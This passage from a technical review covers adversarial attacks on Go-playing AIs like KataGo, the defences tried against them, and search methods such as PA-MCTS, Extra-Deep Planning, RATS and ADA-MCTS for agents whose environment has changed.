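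*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) includes a test of how much a wrong opponent model weakens search. The paper describes programs trained to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero does. In simulated games, the attacker's search uses KataGo's network instead of its own to choose KataGo's moves. One method samples each move from KataGo's policy network, as if KataGo played without search. The other runs KataGo's full search, which takes more computation. Against KataGo with 8 simulations per move, one attacker won 88 per cent of its games with full search and 15 per cent with sampling. The attacker's network and the opponent were the same in both tests, so the difference comes from the predicted replies. A later, stronger attacker did equally well with either method while KataGo used up to 128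 simulations.

### KataGo's blind spot

The first of these attackers won by exploiting a quirk of scoring. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game in a position that human players would have counted as a win for KataGo but the computer rules did not. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar exploit against their own copy of AlphaZero and examined its search. The policy prior for passing was so low that the move entered the tree only near the end of the game. The value network then rated passing a certain win. In one case, enough further search lowered the estimate to 0.23, but passing had already received so many visits that the program passed anyway.

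Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker loses to amateurs. The table shows how often it beat KataGo when KataGo was allowed to pass early.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
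|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 simulations, KataGo is much stronger than any human. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and even with that budget KataGo lost most of its games. The fall in its loss rate from 97 to 72 per cent is real, but the five-game difference between the last two rows could be chance. Tamassia and Böhmer assume that an arbitrarily high budget would eventually correct a network's errors after a change. That may well be true here, but multiplying the budget by more than 2,000 prevented only about a quarter of the losses.

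KataGo's estimates suggest why. For most of a game it went on to lose, it put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Until the simulated play reaches the capture, nearly every leaf contains the same misjudged ring, so averaging over more leaves doesn't remove the error.

The attacker did much worse against Go programs it hadn't trained on, winning 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Human players who learned the trick have beaten both programs, so both have the same weakness. The attacker's win rates were probably low at least partly because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of its actual opponent.

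In chess, however, Timbers and colleagues could exploit an early version of their AlphaZero but not the versions trained for longer. They suspect that the attacker failed against the later versions because it never won a game to learn from, so its failure is only weak evidence that chess programs are safer.

### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the improved KataGo, and it won again, though less often and with more computation per win.

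Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of this defence and two others. In the second, an attacker and a defender took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes small neighbourhoods of the board and then combines them, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Every defended program lost to newly trained attackers. The first row of the table comes from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

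| Defended program | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 / 100,000 | 47% / 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 / 4,096 | 81% / 4% |
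| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps much more against some of these attacks than others. The separately trained attacker in the sixth row almost stopped winning when the defender's search budget rose eightfold. The gift attack also weakened with more search. In that attack, KataGo gives away two stones and needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The simulator applies that rule correctly, so a deep enough search can find the problem. The larger ring attack still worked against a defender using 65,536 simulations.

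The vision transformer's failure suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays its equal may never have to learn how vulnerable a ring can be. A mixed design may still reduce the problem. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated convolutional and transformer layers and started games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The original attacker beat an ordinary network in 70 per cent of these games and the mixed one in 24 per cent. Ju and colleagues didn't test the mixed network against a new attacker trained to beat it, and every defence that Tseng and colleagues tested this way failed.

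### Two meaningless stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, altered single positions instead of using an opponent. They added one or two stones to positions from real games without changing who was winning. They used a stronger search, KataGo's largest network with 800 simulations, to check that the win probability had moved by no more than 0.1. An attack on a game succeeded if at least one altered position made the target's value estimate wrong by 0.5 or more, or led it to choose a move that lowered the value by at least 0.5.

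| KataGo's simulations | Wrong value, up to two stones | Bad move, one stone | Bad move, up to two stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 21% | 68% |

These percentages are based on only 19 games, so 58 per cent means 11 games. After one stone was added, a very small search was slightly worse at choosing moves than no search. In one position that Lan and colleagues show, the prior for the winning move was so low that 50 simulations weren't enough to find it.

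They also tried the method on NoGo, a small board game in which capturing is forbidden. Their trained network, playing without search, beat plain MCTS with 1,000 simulations in all 1,000 games. But in half of the 20 games they examined, they found an altered position where the network made a losing move that plain MCTS could identify as a mistake. A search with no network can therefore be much weaker overall and still be right in some positions where the network is wrong.

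### Adversaries and natural changes

An attacker looks for a network's worst errors, whereas a road closure or a change in friction happens without regard to the network's weaknesses. Lan and colleagues' search for a wrong value queried KataGo about 76,000 times per game on average when KataGo used 50 simulations, and about 1,000 times when it used the network alone. A randomly placed stone would seldom have caused such a blunder. For the same reason, KataGo's 72 per cent loss rate does not estimate how often an old network fails after an ordinary change.

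A single physical change is an easier problem than a determined opponent because it doesn't adapt to a repair. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but their defences failed because the attackers could keep learning. If an engineer retrains a robot's network for a worn tyre, the tyre won't adapt to exploit another weakness.

In another respect, a change in the dynamics is harder to handle than an adversarial opponent, because it makes values wrong that used to be right. The attackers exposed errors that KataGo's network already had, since the best possible result from a Go position doesn't depend on the opponent. Some natural changes also happen to occur where the agent is vulnerable, as when a door closes on its usual route.

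Search corrects its mistakes slowly whether an adversary or a builder put the obstacle there, because extra simulations may help very little until one of them reaches a real result.

### A brick in a new place

Tan and Motani (2022), in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, built a game on a 7 by 7 board where a brick blocks one square and players race to get four in a row. Whoever moves first can always win with correct play, wherever the brick is. They trained AlphaZero for two weeks with the brick in the centre, then moved it diagonally by one square, a change that was not optimised against the network. All programs searched using the brick's actual position. The table shows how often each program won when moving first against a strong opponent that looks two moves ahead and scores positions with a hand-written formula.

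| First player | Brick in the centre | Brick moved | Average over all 49 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MCTS, 1,000 simulations | 9% | 9% | Not tested |
| Plain MCTS, 10,000 simulations | 51% | 51% | Not tested |
| AlphaZero, 100 simulations | 100% | 0% | 28% |
| AlphaZero, 1,000 simulations | 100% | 0% | 74% |
| AlphaZero trained on two brick positions, 100 simulations | 100% | 100% | 62% |
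| AlphaZero trained on three brick positions, 100 simulations | 100% | 100% | 90% |

On the board with the moved brick, plain MCTS wins about half its games and AlphaZero wins none, but this contrast is less certain than it looks. Plain MCTS has identical scores on the two boards in all five match-ups where it both won and lost games, which would be very unlikely if Tan and Motani had played the games separately on each board. They may have run the games once and reported the same figures for both boards. AlphaZero's 100 losses may also be mostly repeats of the same game, since neither it nor its opponent seems to have chosen moves with much randomness.

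Averaged over all 49 squares, the AlphaZero trained on a single board won 74 per cent of its games with 1,000 simulations, although it lost every game with the brick in the position that Tan and Motani chose for their main test. Plain MCTS has no training to go out of date, so it would probably win about half its games on most boards. If so, the old network was the better choice on a typical board, but it was slower, taking 55 seconds per move against 19 for plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations.

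AlphaZero gained a lot from extra search here, unlike in Pettet and colleagues' tests on slippery ice. Tan and Motani used an exploration constant of 1 for results between −1 and 1. With this constant, the search can override an outdated prior much sooner than with a constant of 50.

Training with the brick in different positions helped even more. The network receives the brick's position as a separate input, but it cannot learn what that input means if the brick never moves during training. Training on two positions was enough to win on the moved board, and a network trained on three positions won 98.6 per cent of games over all squares with 1,000 simulations. Varied training should also work for physical changes that an agent can see, such as a moved wall. It should work less well for friction, since a network trained on several surfaces it couldn't tell apart could only learn a compromise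 between them.

The chess network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which learned by imitating ordinary games and used no search, coped partly with similar changes. It followed the rules in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, and in Horde, where one side has a mass of pawns instead of a normal army. But it adapted its strategy only to a limited extent and played much worse than programs that search. Against human players online, it was nearly as good at Chess960 as at normal chess.

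### Moving a network to another game

Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, tested larger changes. They used networks that work on boards of any size and trained one for each variant of nine board games. Then they tested a network trained on one variant, without retraining, by having it play another variant against the network trained on that variant. Each pairing played 300 games.

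| Change | Typical win rate of the transferred network |
|---|---|
| Small board to large board | Often above 50%, up to 100% |
| Large board to small board | Usually below 50%, often well above zero |
| Different board shape or winning condition | Mostly near zero |
| A different game | Mostly near zero, but 97% from Minishogi to the larger game of Shogi |

Networks transferred to larger boards succeeded partly because every network trained for the same time, 20 hours. Games on a larger board take longer to simulate, so the networks trained there had learned from fewer updates than the ones transferred from smaller boards.

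The failures are easier to understand when only the reward changes, as in misère Hex. A player who connects two sides of the board wins in ordinary Hex but loses in the misère version. The moves still lead to the same positions, but the old value network now gives its highest ratings to the positions the player should avoid.

Soemers and colleagues played networks against plain UCT, giving the network 40 iterations per move and UCT 800, but only in games the networks had trained on. They never played a transferred network against plain search, so a transferred network's win rate near zero against a specialist doesn't mean that plain MCTS would have done better.

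Soemers and colleagues gave the transferred networks another 20 hours of training in the new game. Most then played at least as well as networks trained from scratch, but some stayed far behind, especially those moved to Hex from Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count. Draws are common in some variants of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex, and the researchers suggest that the old value estimates may have been too far off for the extra training to correct.

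## Search methods designed for changed environments

Retraining can adapt a network to new dynamics, but it may take hours, and an agent often has to act in the meantime. Researchers have designed several search methods for this interval, and these differ mainly in how they use the old knowledge. PA-MCTS adds the old values to the result of a fresh search. Extra-Deep Planning keeps the old values inside the tree and changes the search to correct them sooner. RATS and ADA-MCTS plan cautiously, because the dynamics may still be changing or the agent may not know them yet.

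### Adding old values to a fresh search

Pettet and colleagues call their method policy-augmented MCTS, or PA-MCTS. The program runs plain MCTS in a current simulator and obtains an average return $\bar{G}(s,a)$ for each action. It then looks up the old action value $Q_0(s,a)$ in a network trained before the change, and plays

$$\arg\max_a\big[\alpha\,Q_0(s,a)+(1-\alpha)\,\bar{G}(s,a)\big].$$

The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the agent uses plain MCTS, to 1, where it follows the old policy without search. The old network doesn't influence the simulations, so it can't keep the search away from a good action the way AlphaZero's policy prior can. Pettet and colleagues also tried using the old values inside the tree, and found that leaving them out worked at least as well.

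The drawback is that the old values keep the same weight however long the search runs. At the closed door, the old network assigns 0.9 to going forward and 0.5 to the detour. Suppose the search has found the true values, 0.475 and 0.5. PA-MCTS then chooses the detour only if $0.425\,\alpha<0.025$, or $\alpha$ below about 0.06. With $\alpha=0.25$, going forward gets a combined value of 0.58, so the agent keeps walking into the door even with unlimited simulations, whereas AlphaZero would eventually get past it.

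A good choice of $\alpha$ is therefore essential. Pettet and colleagues run test episodes in the updated simulator with several values of $\alpha$ and only a few simulations per move, then keep the value that yields the most reward. In CartPole, the best $\alpha$ with 25 simulations per move was nearly always the best with 100. The best $\alpha$ was usually above 0.5 after a small change, but much lower after a large change with plenty of simulations.

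All states share this one weight, although a change may affect only some of them. After the gaps in the maze move, the ideal $\alpha$ would be high below the lower wall, where the old values are still right, and close to zero over most of the grid above it.

### What the PA-MCTS theorems guarantee

The analysis uses two error limits. The old values differ from the new optimal values by at most $\varepsilon$, for which Theorem 1 supplies a (very loose) figure, and the search's estimates differ from them by at most $\delta$. The combined value of any action is then off by at most $\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta$. In the worst case, the best action looks worse by this amount and its closest rival looks better by the same amount. Theorem 2 follows directly. PA-MCTS is certain to choose the best action if

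$$\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta\le\frac{\psi_t}{2},$$

where $\psi_t$ is the action gap in the changed environment. Theorem 3 limits the total loss when the agent repeats such choices at every step:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{2\big(\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta\big)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Neither theorem justifies mixing the two sources. The expression $\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta$ is linear in $\alpha$, so it is minimized by using only the old values if $\varepsilon$ is smaller, or only search if $\delta$ is smaller. Mixing helps when the two sources make different errors, which a worst-case bound does not account for. Suppose three actions are truly worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The old values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, while the search estimates are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. Using either source alone leads to a wrong action, but the averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, so the best action ranks first.

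An agent can't check the condition in Theorem 2 directly, because it doesn't know the new gap. In Corollary 2.2, Pettet and colleagues replace the new gap with its upper limit, $\psi_0+2\varepsilon$, where $\psi_0$ is the old gap. The corollary therefore requires only that $\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta\le\psi_0/2+\varepsilon$. Using the upper limit is the mistake described earlier, and only the lower limit, $\psi_0-2\varepsilon$, is safe.

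Putting the lower limit into Theorem 2 gives a valid condition:

$$\alpha\varepsilon+(1-\alpha)\delta\le\frac{\psi_0}{2}-\varepsilon.$$

The two versions can give very different ranges for the weight. With $\psi_0=0.4$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.3$, the published corollary allows any $\alpha$ from 0.2 upwards, while the corrected condition requires at least 0.6. Suppose the old values of two actions are 0.7 and 0.3, the true new values are 0.65 and 0.35, and the search estimates are 0.35 and 0.65. All the errors are within their limits. PA-MCTS picks the wrong action with $\alpha=0.2$, where the combined values are 0.42 and 0.58, and the right one with $\alpha=0.6$, where they are 0.56 and 0.44.

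Even the corrected condition has little practical use. It can hold only where the old best action is still the best, and in those states the agent could have followed its old policy. It also can't hold in Frozen Lake with the $\varepsilon$ from Theorem 1, because that $\varepsilon$ is in the thousands and no action gap there exceeds 1. The case for PA-MCTS therefore depends on its experimental results.

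### PA-MCTS in practice

In the tests on changed physics and slippery ground, PA-MCTS took its old values from the double deep Q-network (DDQN). The table compares PA-MCTS with the better of its two components and with AlphaZero.

| Test | Better ingredient alone | PA-MCTS | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, gravity 50 | 779 (search) | 2,500 | 1,920 |
| CartPole, gravity 500 | 112 (search) | 955 | 626 |
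| CartPole, pole mass 1.2 kg | 1,250 (old policy) | 1,716 | 2,093 |
| CartPole, pole mass 1.3 kg | 904 (search) | 904 | 1,346 |
| Frozen Lake, moves as intended 33% of the time | 0.866 (search) | 0.936 | 0.114 |
| Cliff Walking, slides 30% of the time | 0.173 (search) | 0.173 | 0.012 |
| Lunar Lander, strongest wind | 113 (old policy) | 113 | −253 |

The two gravity tests give the best evidence for mixing the old policy with search. At a gravity of 50, each alone fell far short of the maximum of 2,500 steps, but the combination reached it. Random rollouts probably detect when the pole is about to fall, while the old values still give higher scores to positions that are easy to control later.

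PA-MCTS gained nothing from mixing on the cliff and in Lunar Lander. Its scores match those of one source alone because the $\alpha$ selected using the test episodes was exactly or almost 0 on the slippery cliff and 1 in Lunar Lander's wind. The ability to fall back on the better source is still useful, and it accounts for much of the lead over AlphaZero, which had no such option. Pettet and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each changed environment but kept AlphaZero's exploration constant at 50, which probably kept it close to its old prior on the slippery cliff. Their claim that PA-MCTS outperforms the other methods in every case is too strong, since AlphaZero is ahead at two of the pole masses.

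An engineer who updates a simulator may get the new parameters slightly wrong. To test the effect of such mistakes, Pettet and colleagues added random errors to the simulator's gravity, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 10. PA-MCTS still beat AlphaZero in most cases. At a true gravity of 500, an error of 10 is 2 per cent, whereas an outdated simulator would be wrong by 98 per cent. The test shows that PA-MCTS tolerates small measurement errors, but it doesn't cover a change that nobody has noticed.

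The saving in time depends on the problem:

| Problem | PA-MCTS | Updating the Q-network | Updating AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 300 simulations per move | 248.8 seconds | 430 seconds | 31,800 seconds |
| Frozen Lake, 3,000 simulations per move | 0.9 seconds | 1,866 seconds | 3,900 seconds |
| Cliff Walking, 1,000 simulations per move | 0.9 seconds | 2,917 seconds | 6,097 seconds |

In CartPole, PA-MCTS takes more than half as long as retraining the Q-network. The published times probably leave out the choice of $\alpha$, though they supposedly include it, because the sweep takes 80 seconds in CartPole and some of the totals are under 3 seconds. Adding the sweep brings the CartPole figure to about 330 seconds. PA-MCTS also has to search again in every episode, while a retrained network needs no further search. PA-MCTS therefore makes most sense when the agent must act immediately,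 or when retraining is as slow as it is for AlphaZero.

### Correcting the old values inside the tree

Extra-Deep Planning (EDP), by Tamassia and Böhmer, keeps AlphaZero's old value network but changes how the search explores. They tested it on their 8 by 8 mazes after moving one or both gaps. The network receives only the agent's two coordinates, so it cannot detect that a wall has moved.

AlphaZero did worst when both gaps switched sides. Its return stayed very low even with a fairly large search budget, with or without the old policy prior. Tamassia and Böhmer had already tuned its exploration constant for these tests, and the best values were 0 and 0.1.

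EDP makes three changes to the search:

- **No exploration bonus.** The program sets the constant $C$ to zero, so each simulation follows the action with the highest average return. This produces long, narrow trees. It also removes the old policy prior, which affects the search only through the bonus.
- **Tree reuse.** After a real move, the program keeps the part of the tree below the new state. If several branches lead to that state, it keeps the deepest one. With four equally explored actions, about a quarter of the tree survives each move, but a long, narrow tree survives almost whole.
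- **Loop blocking.** If a simulated action leads back to a state already on the current path, the program deletes that action from that point in the tree.

Loop blocking deals directly with the closed door. In ordinary AlphaZero, about 25 simulations had to run into the door before discounting made the detour look better. With loop blocking, the first simulated bump leaves the agent on a square it has already visited, so the program deletes the forward action and tries another. Stepping back and forth between two squares also counts as a loop, so simulated paths have to keep reaching new squares, much as in a depth-first search guided by the old values.

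Tree reuse then carries this evidence over to the next real move, so EDP doesn't have to discover the closed door again.

Tamassia and Böhmer tested each maze with ten separately trained networks and ten evaluation runs per network. EDP beat both versions of AlphaZero on every maze, and it solved the reversed ones with small budgets. They then removed one feature at a time on the reversed mazes:

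| Version | Effect on the return |
|---|---|
| Exploration constant of 1 instead of 0 | Clear loss with a small budget, less with a large one |
| No tree reuse | Larger loss, which also shrinks as the budget grows |
| No loop blocking | Return close to zero at every budget |

So a deep tree isn't enough by itself. In a further test, the researchers placed the agent above the lower wall and let it build a tree of 512 nodes. Without loop blocking, the agent kept planning towards the corner where the gap used to be. When the researchers added loop blocking, its simulations reached the goal several times and then concentrated on the route there.

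*Change of Plans!* (Tamassia, 2025) tested the same method with networks trained on empty 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 grids. On a slalom course, which forces the agent to move away from the goal temporarily, EDP was nearly optimal at both sizes. On a 16 by 16 grid with a narrow entrance beside a large dead end, EDP failed to beat AlphaZero, and its return began to rise only at the highest budget. Loop blocking probably helps less there because a large dead end contains many paths that never visit the same square twice.

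None of these tests compares EDP with plain MCTS. Tamassia left plain MCTS out because its results depend heavily on rollout length and its computation is hard to compare with that of a neural network. In early trials, it stayed far from optimal on most of the grids even with large search budgets, probably because the only reward is at the goal and random play seldom reaches it.

### When blocking loops is a mistake

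On slippery ground, loop blocking can remove the best move. In the Frozen Lake test by Pettet and colleagues, the safe first move is into the wall. This move usually leaves the agent where it was, so EDP would treat it as a loop and delete it. Tamassia acknowledges this and expects loop blocking to do serious harm in Frozen Lake. Loop blocking would also be wrong for tasks that require repeated laps or return trips, unless the state records what the agent has already done.

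With continuous states, a program almost never reaches exactly the same state twice, so it has to treat two states as the same if they are close enough. Tamassia tried this in a simulated car task. The car learns to reach a goal in an empty area, choosing from ten combinations of acceleration and steering. In the tests, parked cars block the way, either scattered or in a row. A collision stops the car but carries no penalty.

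EDP reached the goal more often than the AlphaZero versions in both layouts. It also had fewer collisions, though by a smaller margin with the scattered cars. These results are encouraging because the car has to start turning well before it reaches an obstacle. But the method now depends on a distance threshold that someone has to tune. If the threshold is too large, the program may delete useful manoeuvres, such as a small correction to the car's position.

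### Detecting where the network is wrong

An agent could trust its old network until it finds evidence against it. In Tamassia's method for doing this, the program follows the old policy for $n$ steps in the current simulator and calculates

$$y_n=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i r_i+\gamma^n v_\theta(s_n),$$

where $v_\theta$ is the old value network and $r_i$ are the simulated rewards. If the environment is unchanged and the network is accurate, $y_n$ equals $v_\theta(s_0)$, the network's estimate for the starting state. The program reports a harmful change when $y_n$ falls below $(1-\epsilon)\,v_\theta(s_0)$, with a small tolerance $\epsilon$.

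At the closed door, each simulated bump multiplies the estimate by the discount factor, 0.95. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, the third bump triggers the detector, because the estimate has fallen to $0.95^3$, or 0.857, of its original value. The program can then count back to work out where the obstacle is. An ordinary search, which averages its returns, needed about 25 bumps.

Real networks are less consistent. The ones in these tests rated states far from the goal much too low, which delays detection. Suppose the starting state was worth 0.5 before the change but the network rates it at 0.3. As the simulated agent approaches the door, the estimate $y_n$ rises to 0.5, and the agent must then bump into the door 13 times before $y_n$ falls below 90 per cent of 0.3. Tamassia's improved detector compares $y_n$ with the highest estimate so far on the path, which reduces the number of bumps to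 three again.

The tests used a 16 by 16 grid with an obstacle between 3 and 15 steps from the start. The original detector located distant obstacles poorly, while the improved one made almost no errors. Neither detects changes that help the agent, such as a new opening, because both react only to a fall in value along the old route.

The detector also can't show whether the real environment has changed, because it only compares the old network with a simulator that someone has already updated. UA-MCTS instead compares the simulator's predictions with real transitions.

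Tamassia built two kinds of planner that use this detector. In the first, the agent follows its old policy until the detector finds an obstacle. The search then looks for a state that is at least as valuable as the last one before the obstacle and from which the old policy can continue freely. This planner worked well on the small grids but never solved the slalom on the large grid, where the obstacles were too big for the search to find a way around.

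The other planner, Penalty-Driven Deep Planning, lowers the value of states just beyond a detected obstacle during the search. With a large enough budget, it solved the 16 by 16 grid with the narrow entrance, which EDP had failed to solve. But it did worse than EDP on the mazes and the car task, and it has more settings to tune, including the size of the penalty.

### Planning for the worst case

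Lecarpentier and Rachelson introduced risk-averse tree search (RATS) in 2019 for environments that keep changing. The agent knows the current dynamics and a limit on how quickly they can change, but not in which direction. At each decision, the search picks the action with the highest value, assuming the dynamics will be the most harmful that the limit allows.

Suppose a step has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a hole, which gives a reward of −1, and otherwise gives a reward of 1. Its expected reward is 0.8. If the risk can grow by 5 percentage points per step, RATS would add the full increase for each step it looks ahead, so it would use a risk of 20 per cent for the same move two steps from now and value it at 0.6.

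This approach suits icy ground with a safe but slow route. In the NS-Gym tests by Keplinger and colleagues, RATS scored 0.97 on the least slippery version of Frozen Lake, while plain MCTS and AlphaZero scored little more than half that. The approach is less useful when every route carries some danger, because the worst case is then much the same for all actions and provides little basis for choosing between them.

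RATS is also slow, because it considers many possible responses at each step. *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) limited RATS to three steps of lookahead because a single decision took hours at greater depths. Even at three steps, RATS needed 20 to 25 seconds per decision on small grids.

### Learning the new dynamics while acting cautiously

Luo and colleagues consider an agent that knows its environment has changed but not how. Their method, adaptive MCTS (ADA-MCTS), starts with a learned model of the old dynamics and trains a copy of it on real transitions from the new environment. The agent plans cautiously in unfamiliar situations and normally where it has enough new data.

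The model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. The program draws several sets of weights, and each set predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. If the means differ widely, the model was trained on too little data (epistemic uncertainty). The predicted variances measure how random the environment appears (aleatoric uncertainty).

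For every simulated transition, the program compares both kinds of uncertainty in the new model with those in the old one. If neither has risen by more than a set threshold, the program samples the next state from the new model as usual. Otherwise, it assumes the worst next state possible under the old model. This is more pessimistic than RATS, because it treats a move with a 10 per cent chance of ending in a hole as a certain fall.

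To learn faster, the new model starts with the old model's weights and has a few extra inputs that describe how the current version of the environment differs from others. The program can adjust these inputs quickly while keeping what all the versions have in common. Retraining starts once the agent has collected 50 real transitions.

Luo and colleagues tested the method on three grids where the agent at first moves as intended 70 per cent of the time. The scores are discounted rewards, and the agent loses points for falling into a hole or off the cliff. "Old model" means a learned model of the original environment.

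| Environment after the change | MCTS, true dynamics | RATS, true dynamics | MCTS, old model | RATS, old model | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking, 40% as intended | 0.63 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Cliff Walking, 100% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Bridge, 40% | −0.70 | −0.66 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.64 |
| Bridge, 100% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Frozen Lake, 40% | −0.88 | 0.40 | −0.89 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
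| Frozen Lake, 80% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Frozen Lake, 100% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Caution helps when the ground is very slippery and there is a safe route, as on the lake and beside the cliff at 40 per cent. In Bridge at 40 per cent, all the methods do about equally badly. When the ground stops being slippery, caution hurts performance, and plain MCTS, even with the old model, beats ADA-MCTS on all three grids.

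RATS with the old model scores zero on all three grids once the slipping stops. In Frozen Lake, this is probably because it keeps walking into a wall and relying on slips that no longer happen. ADA-MCTS avoids this problem because its new model can learn that the slipping has stopped.

When the ground becomes more slippery, ADA-MCTS probably succeeds more through caution than through learning. Luo and colleagues set the threshold for randomness to zero, so the search plans normally only if the new environment appears no more random than the old one. It should therefore stay cautious throughout on slipperier ground. Their tests of the separate components fit this explanation. A cautious search that learned nothing also did much better than plain MCTS on the slipperiest versions of the lake and the cliff, and learning began to help as the ground became firmer.

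This also explains how the method can work with an outdated model. The worst possible next square is the same whether the agent slips 30 or 60 per cent of the time. A closed door would be a harder test, because nothing in the old model implies that the agent will stay where it is. The worst-case rule would probably keep sending the agent into the door until the new model had learned that it was closed.

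Plain MCTS does suspiciously badly in some of these tests. With the true dynamics and 30,000 simulations per move, it should cross a lake of 16 squares fairly safely, yet its score of −0.88 means it fell into a hole almost every time. Its settings may have been poorly suited to the task, so ADA-MCTS's large lead on the lake is weak evidence against plain search in general. The error bars for plain MCTS on the lake are also consistent with only about 20 episodes per score, which is too few to draw conclusions from the small differences in the table.

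The comparison with RATS is more convincing. ADA-MCTS scored higher in 16 of the 18 settings, even though RATS had the true dynamics. The two exceptions were grids without slipping. ADA-MCTS was also three to seven times as fast, taking 4 to 7 seconds per decision.

### What each method has to know

| Method | Simulator or model | Knowledge of the change | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-MCTS | Current simulator, small errors tolerated | When it happened and what the new dynamics are | Needs test episodes to choose $\alpha$ |
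| Extra-Deep Planning | Current simulator | Already built into the simulator | Deterministic moves and no further changes |
| RATS | Current simulator | Current dynamics and a limit on their future drift | Very short lookahead |
| ADA-MCTS | Learned model of the old environment | That a change has happened | Needs real experience in the new environment |

PA-MCTS, EDP and RATS need a person or another system to detect the change and update the simulator. ADA-MCTS does the updating itself, but has done so only in grids where a single slip probability had changed. Learning a car's dynamics from 50 transitions would be much harder.

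Most of the tests use very small state spaces. The lakes have 9 or 16 squares, the cliff grid has 48, and the largest of Tamassia's grids has 256. CartPole, Lunar Lander and the car task have continuous states, but a few numbers describe each state. With camera images as input, EDP would have difficulty recognising a repeated state, and an unfamiliar obstacle might disturb the network's estimates everywhere, not only near the obstacle.

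A second change can undo the benefit of tree reuse. The saved part of the tree contains transitions and averages from before that change, so the search would start with outdated information even if its simulator were current. Tamassia and Böhmer warn about this for environments that change continually, such as a road with moving traffic. Discarding the tree whenever the dynamics change would avoid this, but if they change at every step, the search would have nothing left to reuse.
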